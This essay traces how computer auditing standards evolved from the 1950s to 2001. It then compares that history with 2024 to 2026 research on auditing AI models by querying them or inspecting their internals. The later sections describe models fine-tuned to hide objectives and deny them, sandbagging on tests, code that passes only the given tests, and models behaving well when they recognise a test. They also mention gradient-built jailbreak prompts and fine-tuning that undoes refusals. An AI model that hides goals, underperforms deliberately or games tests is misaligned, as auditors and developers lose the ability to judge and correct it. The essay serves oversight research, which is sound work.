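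The committee had an interest in defending the existing rules, because it was judging its own institute's standards while lawsuits over the fraud were pending. It did not examine what Equity Funding's auditors had done. In May 1975, a federal jury found three accountants involved with the company guilty. The committee also conceded that ordinary procedures might have missed about $22 million that two foreign companies supposedly owed, because Equity Funding secretly controlled both. But Touche Ross had not been responsible for the earlier audits, and Grosman reached the same view of the computer's role as the committee.

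Testing the company's programs would probably not have helped much, because a program could calculate premiums correctly for people who did not exist. Software such as Auditape would have been more useful, because auditors could have used it to print their own list of loans. It might also have exposed the false policies, which Grosman reported that employees marked with special department numbers or billing codes. An auditor could have sorted the file by code and written to some of the people listed under each.

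The case therefore gave auditors good reason to distrust lists printed by a client but little reason to test programs.

### What the 1974 standard required

The AICPA's new standard was Statement on Auditing Standards No. 3 (SAS 3), *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control* (1974). It started from auditors' existing duty to study a client's accounting controls, which protect its assets and the reliability of its financial records. Auditors did not have to study administrative controls, which concern matters such as efficiency and personnel.

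SAS 3 applied this duty to computer systems. If a program rejected orders from customers over their credit limits, the auditor had to consider that check just as if a clerk had done it. An auditor who studied only the clerks would have left out part of the client's accounting control.

The AICPA then drafted a detailed guide, *Auditor's study and evaluation of internal control in EDP systems* (1976), and published the finished version under the same title (AICPA, 1977). The draft recommended procedures for studying computer controls, outlined typical compliance tests, and discussed how a weakness might affect the rest of the audit. Another draft guide (AICPA, 1978) described the tools auditors could use on computerized records and related each to a purpose, such as understanding the system or testing individual transactions.

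None of these documents forbade auditing around the computer. Auditors who chose not to rely on a client's controls did not have to test whether those controls worked, but they could not reduce their direct tests of the amounts. An auditor with good source documents and a complete register could study the system, decide that testing its programs was not worth the cost, and trace more transactions instead.

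Even an auditor who relied on a control inside a program could test it from its results. The AICPA's computer specialists gave the example of using the auditor's own software to search a year's sales for any that broke the company's credit policy. If there were none, the auditor had some evidence that the control worked, but not that it would have stopped a kind of order that no customer had placed.

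### When direct tests might not be enough

The computer specialists were less sure that auditors would always have this choice. The AICPA's *Management, Control and Audit of Advanced EDP Systems* (1977), a set of non-binding guidelines, covered integrated systems. After a single sale, such a system might produce the invoice and update the records, as RAMAC did, and also check whether any parts needed reordering and calculate the salesperson's commission. In older systems, several departments had handled these steps, each with some form of approval, and an auditor could follow a typical sale from one department to the next.

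Designers of the new systems also wanted to eliminate large amounts of printing and paperwork. This meant that the option of not relying on controls "may not exist" for auditors.

The task force illustrated the problem with a bank's cash dispenser, which made two records of each withdrawal, one for the customer and one that the machine kept to support the bank's daily totals. An auditor could use the machine's copy as evidence if the bank controlled how the dispenser started transactions and who handled the records. If those controls were poor, examining more copies would not help, because the same unreliable process had produced all of them. The auditor might get better evidence by writing to customers. If that failed, the controls might be so weak that no further testing would support a conclusion.

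This argument was stronger than the general complaint that auditors could not see inside the computer. If the system produces both the accounting record and the document that supports it, a match between them is very weak evidence that either is right.

Much of the guidelines, however, concerned the future. They illustrated an advanced system with an imaginary business called Ultimate Corporation, and the task force said it was identifying problems rather than offering final solutions. Blank had made a similar forecast in 1956, but Davis still found plenty of paper in 1968.

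The task force wanted auditors to take part while a client was designing a system, because adding controls afterward was expensive. It proposed logs of who had done what, and "audit hooks" that would let an auditor's program pick out transactions as the system processed them. GAO set government auditors a similar goal of reviewing the design of new systems as a normal part of their work, although it recognized that this might not always be feasible.

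### Why the AICPA proposed to withdraw SAS 3

In September 1983 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed to replace SAS 3, which dealt with computers, with only amendments to existing standards (AICPA, *The effects of computer processing on the examination of financial statements*, 1983).

The board had two reasons. It believed that auditors planning an audit considered a client's computer at the same time as other features of the business, and in essentially the same way. It also thought that some of the wording in SAS 3 was inconsistent with its other standards. Auditors had to make at least a minimum study of every client's accounting controls, and the board wanted to make clear that this minimum was the same whether the client kept its books by computer or by hand.

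This removed the special status of computers. An auditor could not study a client's controls less because they were in a program, and did not automatically have to study them more. The change also suggests how ordinary computers had become, since a separate standard for computer audits made less sense as most audits came to involve computers.

### What auditors did in practice

Practice changed more slowly than the rules. Four years after Equity Funding collapsed, EDP Analyzer's *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control* (1977) complained that internal auditors tended to audit around the computer. This was a general impression rather than a count, and SAS 3 did not bind internal auditors, so it is poor evidence of whether outside auditors followed the standard. It does suggest that the method was still in use after the scandal.

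EDP Analyzer was introducing a large study called Systems Auditability and Control. The Institute of Internal Auditors had begun planning it in 1974 because some of its committee members believed internal auditors were not auditing computers adequately. IBM paid $500,000 for the work, and Stanford Research Institute carried it out.

The researchers first surveyed 500 American companies by mail to define the field. They then chose another 500 organizations that spent at least $22,000 a month renting computer equipment, 261 of them in regulated industries. Each received three questionnaires, one for its executives, one for its data processing director and one for its chief auditor. About 57% (283) responded. The researchers telephoned 100 of the nonrespondents to check whether they differed from the respondents. They also wrote to almost 100 government agencies and almost 600 organizations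 in Canada, Europe and Japan, and visited 45 organizations to study their methods.

They found 28 audit techniques in use. EDP Analyzer listed the five most common without saying what percentage of organizations used each:

1. General-purpose audit software.
2. Tracing the flow of transactions, and the controls over them, through both manual and computer processing.
3. Test data, such as test decks.
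4. Parallel operation of two systems.
5. Tagged transactions, which an auditor marks in order to follow them through the system.

The list describes relatively advanced organizations because the researchers sought out large computer users with developed practices. Even in these organizations, the most common technique was a way of auditing with the computer, and none of the five techniques required an auditor to read code. Nearly all the organizations contacted treated computer auditing as a specialty within internal audit, the researchers reported. The researchers considered most available tools inadequate even for batch systems.

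Program errors gave these auditors a better reason to examine programs than Equity Funding had. EDP Analyzer summarized GAO reports on federal computers, which each year issued payments, bills and orders worth about $44 billion without anyone reviewing them. In 30 of the 32 cases GAO's sources had studied, the programs used incomplete, inappropriate or wrong decision rules. A Veterans Administration program accepted incomplete records and filled the gaps with standard values, which led to about $700,000 in overpayments. An Army program chose which depot would ship supplies without first checking the nearest one, at an estimated cost of $900,000 a year.

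An auditor working around the Army's computer could have found a valid order and a matching delivery for every shipment. The fault was that the program lacked a rule. The Army had spent the money, so its accounts could record the shipping costs correctly without showing the waste. This helps explain why internal and government auditors had more reason to study programs than an outside auditor, whose opinion covered only the financial statements.

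The crimes that GAO studied were closer to Equity Funding. Users of the systems, rather than computer staff, committed at least 50 of the 69 crimes, most commonly by entering false transactions. Audits or special reviews had uncovered 13 of the 57 cases that GAO did not study in depth. In five of the 12 cases that it did study in depth, auditors had not reviewed the system's controls. Such a review might have revealed that one person could both enter and approve a payment, even if the program had no errors.

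Dutch auditors relied on direct tests for much longer. *Fifty years of IT auditing* (2023), a retrospective in the Dutch journal *Compact*, describes financial audits of the early 1970s in which the quality of a client's computer system was "not relevant at all." Auditors took large samples and checked them in detail. The first computer audit specialists were mainly programmers who helped auditors choose those samples. One large firm, now part of KPMG, employed as many as thirty. They often wrote their programs in COBOL, a language for business software, carried them to clients on punched cards, and ran them on the clients' machines.

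In the 1980s these specialists also began to assess clients' security and controls. The Dutch professional body adopted a method for this in a 1988 publication. The balance shifted toward relying on controls only in the 1990s, and by then the group of thirty programmers had disappeared. More recently, some Dutch auditors have returned to direct tests, because few organizations have computer controls strong enough for an audit to rely on them alone.

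Compact's account draws heavily on one firm and dates events only by decade. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that Equity Funding settled the dispute in 1973, because auditors in a country with large accounting firms and many computers mostly continued as before for another twenty years.

### The limit that SAS 94 set

In May 2001 the AICPA added the warning of 1977 to its main standard on internal control through an amendment, SAS 94, *The Effect of Information Technology on the Auditor's Consideration of Internal Control* (2001). In every audit, the auditor had to understand how the relevant controls were designed and whether the client had put them into operation. Whether to test that they worked was a separate decision, which depended on control risk (the risk that a client's controls will fail to prevent or catch a material error) and detection risk (the risk that the auditor's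 direct tests will miss one).

A simplified calculation shows how the controls and the audit can make up for each other. Suppose a material error has occurred, and the auditor will accept at most a 5% chance that both the controls and the audit miss it.

| Auditor's approach | Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Chance that the error escapes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliance on controls | 100% | 5% | 5% |
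| Tests show moderate controls | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Tests show strong controls | 25% | 20% | 5% |

An auditor who works around the computer and does not rely on its controls is in the first row, and needs direct tests that miss no more than 5% of such errors. If the records are such poor evidence that even the best direct tests would miss 20%, the auditor cannot reduce the chance of missing the error below 20% without testing the controls. To reach 5%, the auditor must show that the controls stop at least three-quarters of such errors.

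The calculation is also too generous because it assumes that the direct tests work equally well whether or not the controls do. In the cash dispenser example, a faulty control could produce both the error and the document that seemed to confirm the wrong amount.

SAS 94 required the auditor to obtain evidence that the relevant controls were well designed and working if direct tests alone could not reduce detection risk enough for some part of the accounts. The PCAOB's AU Section 319, which combined SAS 94 with two earlier standards, took its warning about purely electronic evidence from SAS 94.

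For example, a telephone company's equipment might record the length of each call, and a program might price it and add it to the customer's bill. No clerk writes anything down, and few customers could say whether a call three weeks ago lasted four minutes or five. An auditor could recalculate every price from the recorded lengths and still not know whether the lengths were right or whether the system had recorded every call. To find out, the auditor would have to test the controls over the recording.

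Elsewhere, the AICPA still let auditors rely entirely on direct tests if controls were irrelevant to the item, unlikely to work, or inefficient to evaluate, as long as the auditors were satisfied that direct tests would be effective. Auditors could also ignore systems that did not affect the accounts, such as an airline's system for maintaining flight schedules.

Auditors could test a control without reading a program. The Journal of Accountancy, explaining SAS 94 to practitioners, noted that auditors had long distinguished application controls from general controls. An application control, such as the payroll program's limit of 80 hours, checks particular transactions. General controls protect many programs, for example by requiring approval for changes and restricting who can make them.

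With this distinction, auditors had a routine answer to what Davis called the problem of the program. They could test the 80-hour limit on one day, then test the general controls to judge whether anyone could have changed it during the rest of the year. Davis had already suggested this approach in 1968, and Compact describes Dutch auditors doing much the same in the 1990s. Auditors still had to trust evidence about people and procedures. After 2002, regulators were still asking them how they could be sure that nobody had altered the data or the controls.

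In 2026 the rules still leave the choice of method to the auditor, within similar limits. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12*, which the board has since renumbered, tells auditors of American public companies to understand the specific risks that computer systems create for a company's controls over financial reporting. In Australia, the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2020) describes a range of systems, from those with little or simple data that someone can verify manually to those with large volumes of complex data. CPA Ireland teaches that whether to test computer controls depends on how much the client uses its computers, how important they are to the business, and how complex they are. The auditor has to test the controls when direct tests alone cannot provide enough evidence, and may do fewer direct tests if the controls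 work.

### Weighing the possible causes

The best-supported explanation is that the dispute ended because companies gradually stopped producing records that were independent of their programs. The AICPA eventually limited auditing around the computer where those records were missing. Other developments affected how soon auditors noticed the problem and how well they could respond.

| Possible cause | When it mattered |
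|---|---|
| The Equity Funding fraud | Exposed in 1973 |
| Auditing standards | SAS 3 in 1974, the proposal to replace it in 1983, SAS 94 in 2001 |
| Disappearing printouts | Forecast in 1956, limited in 1968, a growing concern in 1977, part of the standard in 2001 |
| Cheaper audit software | Auditape in the 1960s, personal computers in the 1980s |
| Specialist staff | Rare in 1965, still a separate specialty in 1977 |

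The Equity Funding scandal came too late to change the advice of the leading writers, who had recommended testing programs since the 1950s. It may have sped up SAS 3 or helped the Institute of Internal Auditors raise money for its study. EDP Analyzer said executives would probably not worry much about controls until someone reported a substantial loss, and Equity Funding was such a loss. But the AICPA's own inquiry recommended no new rules on computer records. Many people were still auditing around the computer in 1977, which suggests that the fraud had not discredited the method.

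The standards had a clearer effect. SAS 3 turned Davis's unofficial advice into a duty, so outside auditors in the United States could no longer leave the computer out of their study of a client's controls. This ended the careless version of auditing around the computer, at least on paper, but auditors could still use the careful version, in which they studied the controls and then relied on source documents. The standards themselves also need explaining, since something must have persuaded the AICPA to restrict in 2001 a choice it had left open in 1974.

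The loss of independent records best explains that restriction. The AICPA required tests of controls only where direct tests could not provide enough evidence. A single large bank loan may sit in a very complex computer system, but the auditor can write to the bank and confirm it. Almost nobody outside a telephone company has a record of the millions of calls it prices automatically. If fear of fraud had been the main reason for SAS 94, the AICPA might have required tests of controls in every audit, or in every audit of a complex system.

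This explanation is weakened by its reliance mostly on auditors' own descriptions. Auditors had often predicted the change would come sooner than it did, and they described the trend without measuring how many companies had stopped printing which records, so it is hard to say when the change became large enough to matter. By 2001 the AICPA considered it large enough to issue a rule, SAS 94.

Audit software may even have slowed the change. An auditor with a complete copy of the client's file and good outside evidence had less reason to examine the programs. In the Netherlands, auditors used audit software less as they relied more on controls, so the software is unlikely to have caused the change there.

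Specialists affected the pace of the change more than its direction. Few accounting firms employed a full-time programmer in 1965, and no standard could have made the rest competent to judge controls inside a program. By 1982 the guide edited by Hannan had whole chapters on subjects as narrow as auditing a single operating system. But GAO (1983) observed that the knowledge auditors needed seemed to grow exponentially as smaller and smaller organizations bought computers. A small accounting firm whose clients had just bought their first computers could therefore still have been auditing around them in the 1980s, for much the same reasons as the firms in Wacek's 1959 survey.

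## 2024 to 2026: querying AI models versus inspecting their internals

By 2024, people who tested AI systems disagreed in a similar way about whether to judge a system by its answers or examine its internals. Much of the dispute concerned large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and reply to questions in ordinary language. Some developers had let outsiders test their most advanced models, but as far as the public knew, these testers could mostly just ask questions and read the replies.

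### What each kind of access allows

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Llama 3.3, a Meta model used in two of the experiments below, has about 70 billion of them. When someone types a prompt, such as a question or instruction, the computer combines it with the weights in a long series of calculations. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from prompt to prompt. The final calculation gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the model builds its reply one piece at a time. Nobody wrote the weights by hand, and a person who looks at them sees no readable instructions.

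A developer can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This changes its weights and can change its behavior.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished four main kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's replies | Run standard tests and write prompts meant to make the model fail |
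| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each next word | Use that information to guide the search for failures |
| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to fine-tune | Calculate which prompts would cause failures, interpret the activations, retrain the model |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results | Trace a problem to its source and choose tests the developer has not run |

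Developers worry that auditors with white-box access might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors run any analysis they liked on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors work on site.

### Two positions on access

An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argued that an auditor who works this way can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular phrase sets off.

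An auditor with the weights can calculate the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each part of the prompt would push the model toward a harmful reply, and then make the changes with the largest effect. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no person would think of typing. Casper and colleagues noted that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models whose developers kept the weights private, used prompts that the attackers had first calculated this way on a public model. These attacks are good evidence for the power of gradients, but they also show that outsiders got some of the benefit without the private weights.

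Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that don't normally appear in a model's replies. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a few examples can undo the refusals. Outside-the-box access, which includes access to training data, can reveal problems at their source. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets have found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked.

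Casper and colleagues made a more tentative case for interpretability, the study of what a model's weights and activations represent. In their example, an auditor worries that a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. Questioning the model can only turn up examples of this. But if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to adjust its answers to the user's politics. This argument requires a classifier good enough to find the information if it is there. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that such methods were imperfect and still under development.

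Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because a model's replies are definitely evidence about that model. A training dataset full of insults, by contrast, does not prove that the model insults anyone. They also pointed out that a black-box test exposes fewer trade secrets, costs less, and still works after the developer changes the model's design.

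They proposed treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Suppose an auditor sends a hiring model 500 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The model treats both applicants alike in 470 pairs and favors the man in 22 of the other 30. The auditor presumes that the model is fair, as a court presumes innocence, and calculates how likely such a result would be under that presumption. If the model were equally likely to favor men and women, it would favor the man in 22 or more of 30 pairs only about 0.8% of the time. An auditor who had decided in advance to accept a 5% risk of a false accusation would reject the presumption.

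An auditor can do the calculation without the model's weights, but must already have a suspicion to test. To discover that the model favored applicants from one particular university, for example, the auditor would have to think of varying the university. Cen and Alur were mainly concerned with audits against preset criteria, while Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to find failures that nobody had foreseen, which explains much of the difference between them.

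They also agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur accepted that a model's replies cannot reveal its developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. Casper and colleagues called white-box and outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit. They still disagreed about how often an auditor needs full access. Cen and Alur thought auditors often did not need full access to the way a model was built, because nobody can tailor a large-scale audit program to every system.

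### Games with a known answer

Both papers relied on argument and earlier research. To measure how much access helps, researchers need a model whose fault they already know. They usually fine-tune a model to misbehave in a particular way, then ask auditors who do not know the fault to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored during training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

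Four teams are too few to show which kind of access led to success. A team with both the weights and the training data might succeed because of either one, or because its members asked good questions. Separating these explanations would require teams that differed in only one kind of access, and enough of them to rule out luck. Participants also cannot play the game again once they know the answer.

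Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which they could run repeatedly, adding one tool at a time. Neither they nor the other researchers discussed below gave the auditor the model's training data, so their experiments can measure how much access to a model's internals adds to querying, but not how much the training data would add.

### Finding planted behaviors

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. Some flatter every user. Others favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, or give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Half learned their behavior from sample conversations and half from documents that described it. All were then trained not to admit the behavior.

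The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the audited model in every run. Sheshadri and colleagues tested chat alone and chat combined with each of 12 tools, running the auditor 16 times on each model, or almost 900 times for every combination. At the end of each run, the auditor listed ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools were all black-box. One raised success to 58.0% by having a second AI model write varied text fragments for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Having the target write the user's messages instead of its own gave 53.2%, and writing the beginning of its reply for it gave 51.6%. When the auditor had to write all the fragments itself, without the second model, the three techniques did no better than chat.

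The white-box tools worked in several ways:

- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into "features", each with a label such as "AI regulation".
- The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the calculation into the words they would produce if the calculation ended there.
- An activation oracle is another language model that answers questions about activations.
- Steering adds numbers to the activations to push the model toward, for example, honesty.

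These tools helped with one group of models, those that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admitting their behavior. Average success for this group rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the average fell by three to four points. Steering toward honesty did worst, at 22.3% across the 56 models, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, which misled the auditor.

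Individual cases varied more than the averages. One set of models was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one version, the auditor found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the models that praised Anthropic researchers. When the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditor learned something about the training data without access to it.

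A tool could also turn up the right clue without the auditor recognizing it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general coding questions and never found the cheating.

AuditBench is strong evidence that an auditor who queries a model skillfully can outperform one who adds these white-box tools to ordinary chat. It is weaker evidence about the value of inspecting internals in general. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle all read activations from 50 general prompts, which might never have triggered a behavior that appears only in special circumstances. The best black-box tools let the auditor aim prompts at whatever it suspected. A more capable auditor might also have made better use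 of the clues from the white-box tools.

The results also depend on the behavior. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted three biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, in models that answered medical questions. They made 163 of these models and had an AI auditor investigate each one, with and without white-box tools. For the racial bias, all three tools improved the auditor's description of the fault. For a bias toward aggressive treatment of young patients, steering lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

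When the auditor relied on querying, without any white-box tools, it scored better on models whose explanations of their reasoning more often mentioned the patient's race, age or sex (a correlation of 0.79).

### When the model explains itself

If prompting a model reveals the real reason for its decisions, a white-box tool might appear useful only because nobody prompted the model properly. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to rule out this explanation.

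Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model read ten facts about a car, such as its color, year and horsepower, and decided whether to buy it. The rule used one to four of these facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule accurately, a third learned to give a false explanation that named other facts, and a third were not trained to explain their rule.

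An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases. In some runs it also saw the model's explanations of the ten decisions or the output of one white-box tool. It predicted this percentage correctly:

| What the auditor saw | No training in explaining | Accurate explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
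| Decisions and the model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Each figure is uncertain by about two points either way. Relevance patching, a refined use of gradients, helped in all three groups, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoder made almost no difference. Asking the model was the most effective method where its explanations of its own behavior were accurate.

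Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any white-box tool can help an auditor predict a model's next decision. Let *I* be the information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about that decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the earlier decisions, the explanation and the facts of the new case. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy, expressed as a fraction, by at most √(*I*/2). If an honest explanation already determines the decision, *I* is zero and looking inside the model cannot improve the prediction.

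They also studied why the tools differed, using 80 of the car-buying models. Each tool scored the importance of every fact about the car. Whether the model's rule used a fact explained about 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but about 2% in scores from the logit lens. Which fact was being scored explained 47% of the variation with the logit lens. For example, the logit lens might show that the model was processing the car's color whether or not color affected the decision. Gradients are better suited to showing what the model does with the information, which is what an auditor needs to know.

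Access to internals still helped only modestly, even though the rules were simple. When the rule used four facts, no method got more than about 61% right on models with no training in explaining. A simple program without access to internals did surprisingly well. It assumed the rule was a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no questions, and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions. It averaged 77.1% on the same group of models, so knowing the form of the rule may have helped nearly half as much as the best white-box tool. In a real audit, such knowledge might come from the developer's documents.

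But some of these models may have been poor subjects. Wang and colleagues checked 80 of the models that had not been trained to give explanations and found that fine-tuning had damaged their ordinary conversation. One gave no reason when asked for one. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models by a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most on those whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, and in their own medical models the pattern reversed for one of the biases. But it suggests that a white-box tool can fail because of how researchers built the test model. The same problem could affect any experiment with planted behavior, including AuditBench.

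### What fine-tuning adds

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two partners gave human auditors different access to AI models at different stages. A sandbagging model performs worse on a test than it could, so a developer might release it without realizing what it can do. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. Including three that were not, some of which behaved oddly, made it possible to count false accusations.

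The auditors first had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes (simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in activations). They classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagging model and accusing all three innocent ones. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many of the tests, but they also produced false positives, and the auditors had trouble deciding when to trust the probes.

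The auditors then had another 80 hours in which they could fine-tune the same models. Training on a single correct answer from the test brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. But it also improved some models that were not sandbagging, because they learned from the example. The auditors now classified two of the five correctly, still worse than chance.

One team and five models are too few to establish how often any method works. The auditors also began the second stage with 160 hours of experience with the same models, though they had not learned their score. The clearest result is that fine-tuning let auditors find out what the models could do but did not reliably show which ones had been underperforming. A developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release may need to know only what it can do.

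### Behaviors that nobody planted

A company's real model has unintended faults. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in ordinary conversations and tested their causes by changing the prompts.

In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 model to explain code that picked a random number. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. It was misled by the names of the code's two settings, "max" and "min", which did not work as a maximum and minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

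Like the paired job applications, the method involves changing one thing and seeing whether the result changes. An AI agent investigated each behavior for about $1 to $2 and needed no access to the model's internals.

Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test three white-box tools. A separate AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and predicted whether a change to the prompt would change the behavior. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another AI model spent a night trying to find better ways to use the tools.

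This negative result is more credible because Karvonen led the work on activation oracles and his three coauthors had helped to develop the natural-language autoencoder.

They attribute the contrast with earlier games to how fine-tuning plants a behavior. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, that word may appear in its activations even though nobody has mentioned it, and an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. With the random-number mistake, the cause was already in the prompt. The tools could show that the model was processing "max" and "min", but not that these names caused the error. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the prompt changes that affected a behavior.

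Karvonen and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case auditors would need to study the weights or the calculations that connect one activation to another. Activations may contain the information, but in a form that present tools cannot extract. Or the predictor may need a better way to use the tools' output. They did not test gradients, so their result does not contradict the gains in *Pando*.

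They also questioned whether the tools were better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. The developers of the natural-language autoencoder had published four cases in which it helped them find the cause of a strange behavior. In one, a model answered English prompts in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. When Karvonen and colleagues described each behavior to Claude Opus without mentioning the cause, it could guess the cause in all four cases.

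These experiments cover only behaviors that an auditor can test by editing a prompt. For those behaviors, an auditor who can query the model does not need a tool to predict the outcome. Inspecting the model's internals would be more valuable for questions that no prompt edit could settle.

### When a model recognizes a test

One such question is whether a model behaved well only because it recognized that it was being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which leading models could tell they were being evaluated and sometimes behaved differently as a result.

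Evaluation awareness weakens black-box evidence because an auditor's sample of replies may not represent the model's behavior in ordinary use. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 2% of one type of request. An auditor would need about 150 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. If the model recognizes 80% of the tests and answers those safely, the harmful replies fall to 0.4% of tests and the auditor needs about 750, and if it recognizes every test and answers safely, no number of tests will reveal the problem.

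A model that suspects it is being tested may or may not say so in its reply. Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for unspoken awareness of testing in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. Nobody knows the right answer in such cases, and Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic presented most of its examples with warnings about how far to trust the tools. They consider their own negative result a bad sign for such uses because the tools failed on questions whose answers anyone could check.

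Evaluation awareness may be easier to detect than the cause of a coding mistake. An ordinary-looking prompt doesn't have to mention a test, so the idea of one might stand out in the model's activations, as a secret word does. Finding it there would not prove that it changed the reply. An auditor could try to suppress the idea by steering and see whether the model behaved differently, but steering can also distort a model's answers, as the false confessions in AuditBench showed.

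## How far the comparison between computer audits and AI audits holds

Raji and colleagues (2020) drew this comparison in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which used lessons from older industries to propose a way for companies to audit their own AI systems. They recount that auditors kept working "around the computer" until the Equity Funding scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build more controls into their accounting systems, which auditors then had to examine directly. The AICPA's inquiry gives reason to doubt the part about Equity Funding. That doubt does not affect their practical point, which is that auditors inside the company can find risks that outside auditors cannot, because outside auditors can usually reach only a model's outputs.

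Casper and colleagues make a looser comparison. They liken black-box testing of AI to judging software without reading or changing its source code.

### Matching the methods

Each of the main methods of computer auditing has a rough counterpart in AI auditing:

| Computer audit | Closest counterpart for AI | Main weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing output to source documents | Checking answers or decisions that a deployed system has already given | Often no document shows what the right answer was |
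| Test deck | Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | The same input can produce different outputs |
| Reading the program | Interpretability | Nobody wrote the weights as instructions |
| Reviewing the computer department's controls | Outside-the-box access | It is hard to say how much a good procedure reduces the risk |

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, works much as Davis's payroll auditor did. She replied to Casper and colleagues in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She collects all the historical data she can get and checks how the system treated real people, rather than inventing inputs. She does not try to understand the code, and doubts that its programmers really understand it either. If an algorithm treats Black patients badly, she thinks the auditor's job is to establish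 that and the engineers' job is to find the cause. In her view, an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest.

This is close to the old argument that the auditor's opinion concerned the financial statements and not the program. Because O'Neil uses every available record instead of a sample, she could also catch an error that affects 0.2% of cases, if something in the data shows that those cases are wrong. But historical data contains only situations that have already come up. Cen and Alur call an audit of past behavior retrospective and contrast it with a prospective audit, which can test situations that have not happened yet.

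O'Neil's method also requires more access than "black box" suggests. Companies give her their records, or a regulator makes them do so. A researcher who can only type questions into a chatbot cannot see what it told anyone else, and is in effect running a test deck. In 1960s terms, most black-box testing of language models is therefore auditing *through* the computer, and the testers lack the records that made auditing around the computer workable.

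An auditor also learns less from a test deck about a language model than about a payroll program. Davis thought one test transaction of each type was enough, because the program would treat the next one the same way. Developers usually let a language model choose among likely next words partly at random, so it can give a safe reply to a prompt one time and a harmful reply the next. If this happens one time in ten, a single test would miss it 90% of the time, and an auditor would need to send the prompt 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing it (0.9^29 is about 4.7%). A deck of 1,000 prompts would then need 29,000 replies, and rewording a prompt might change the rate. But software can send all those prompts and often mark the replies, while Davis's auditors had to work out every paycheck by hand.

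Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The factory auditors of the 1960s had some protection against this, because the computer supervisors did not know which transactions to expect.

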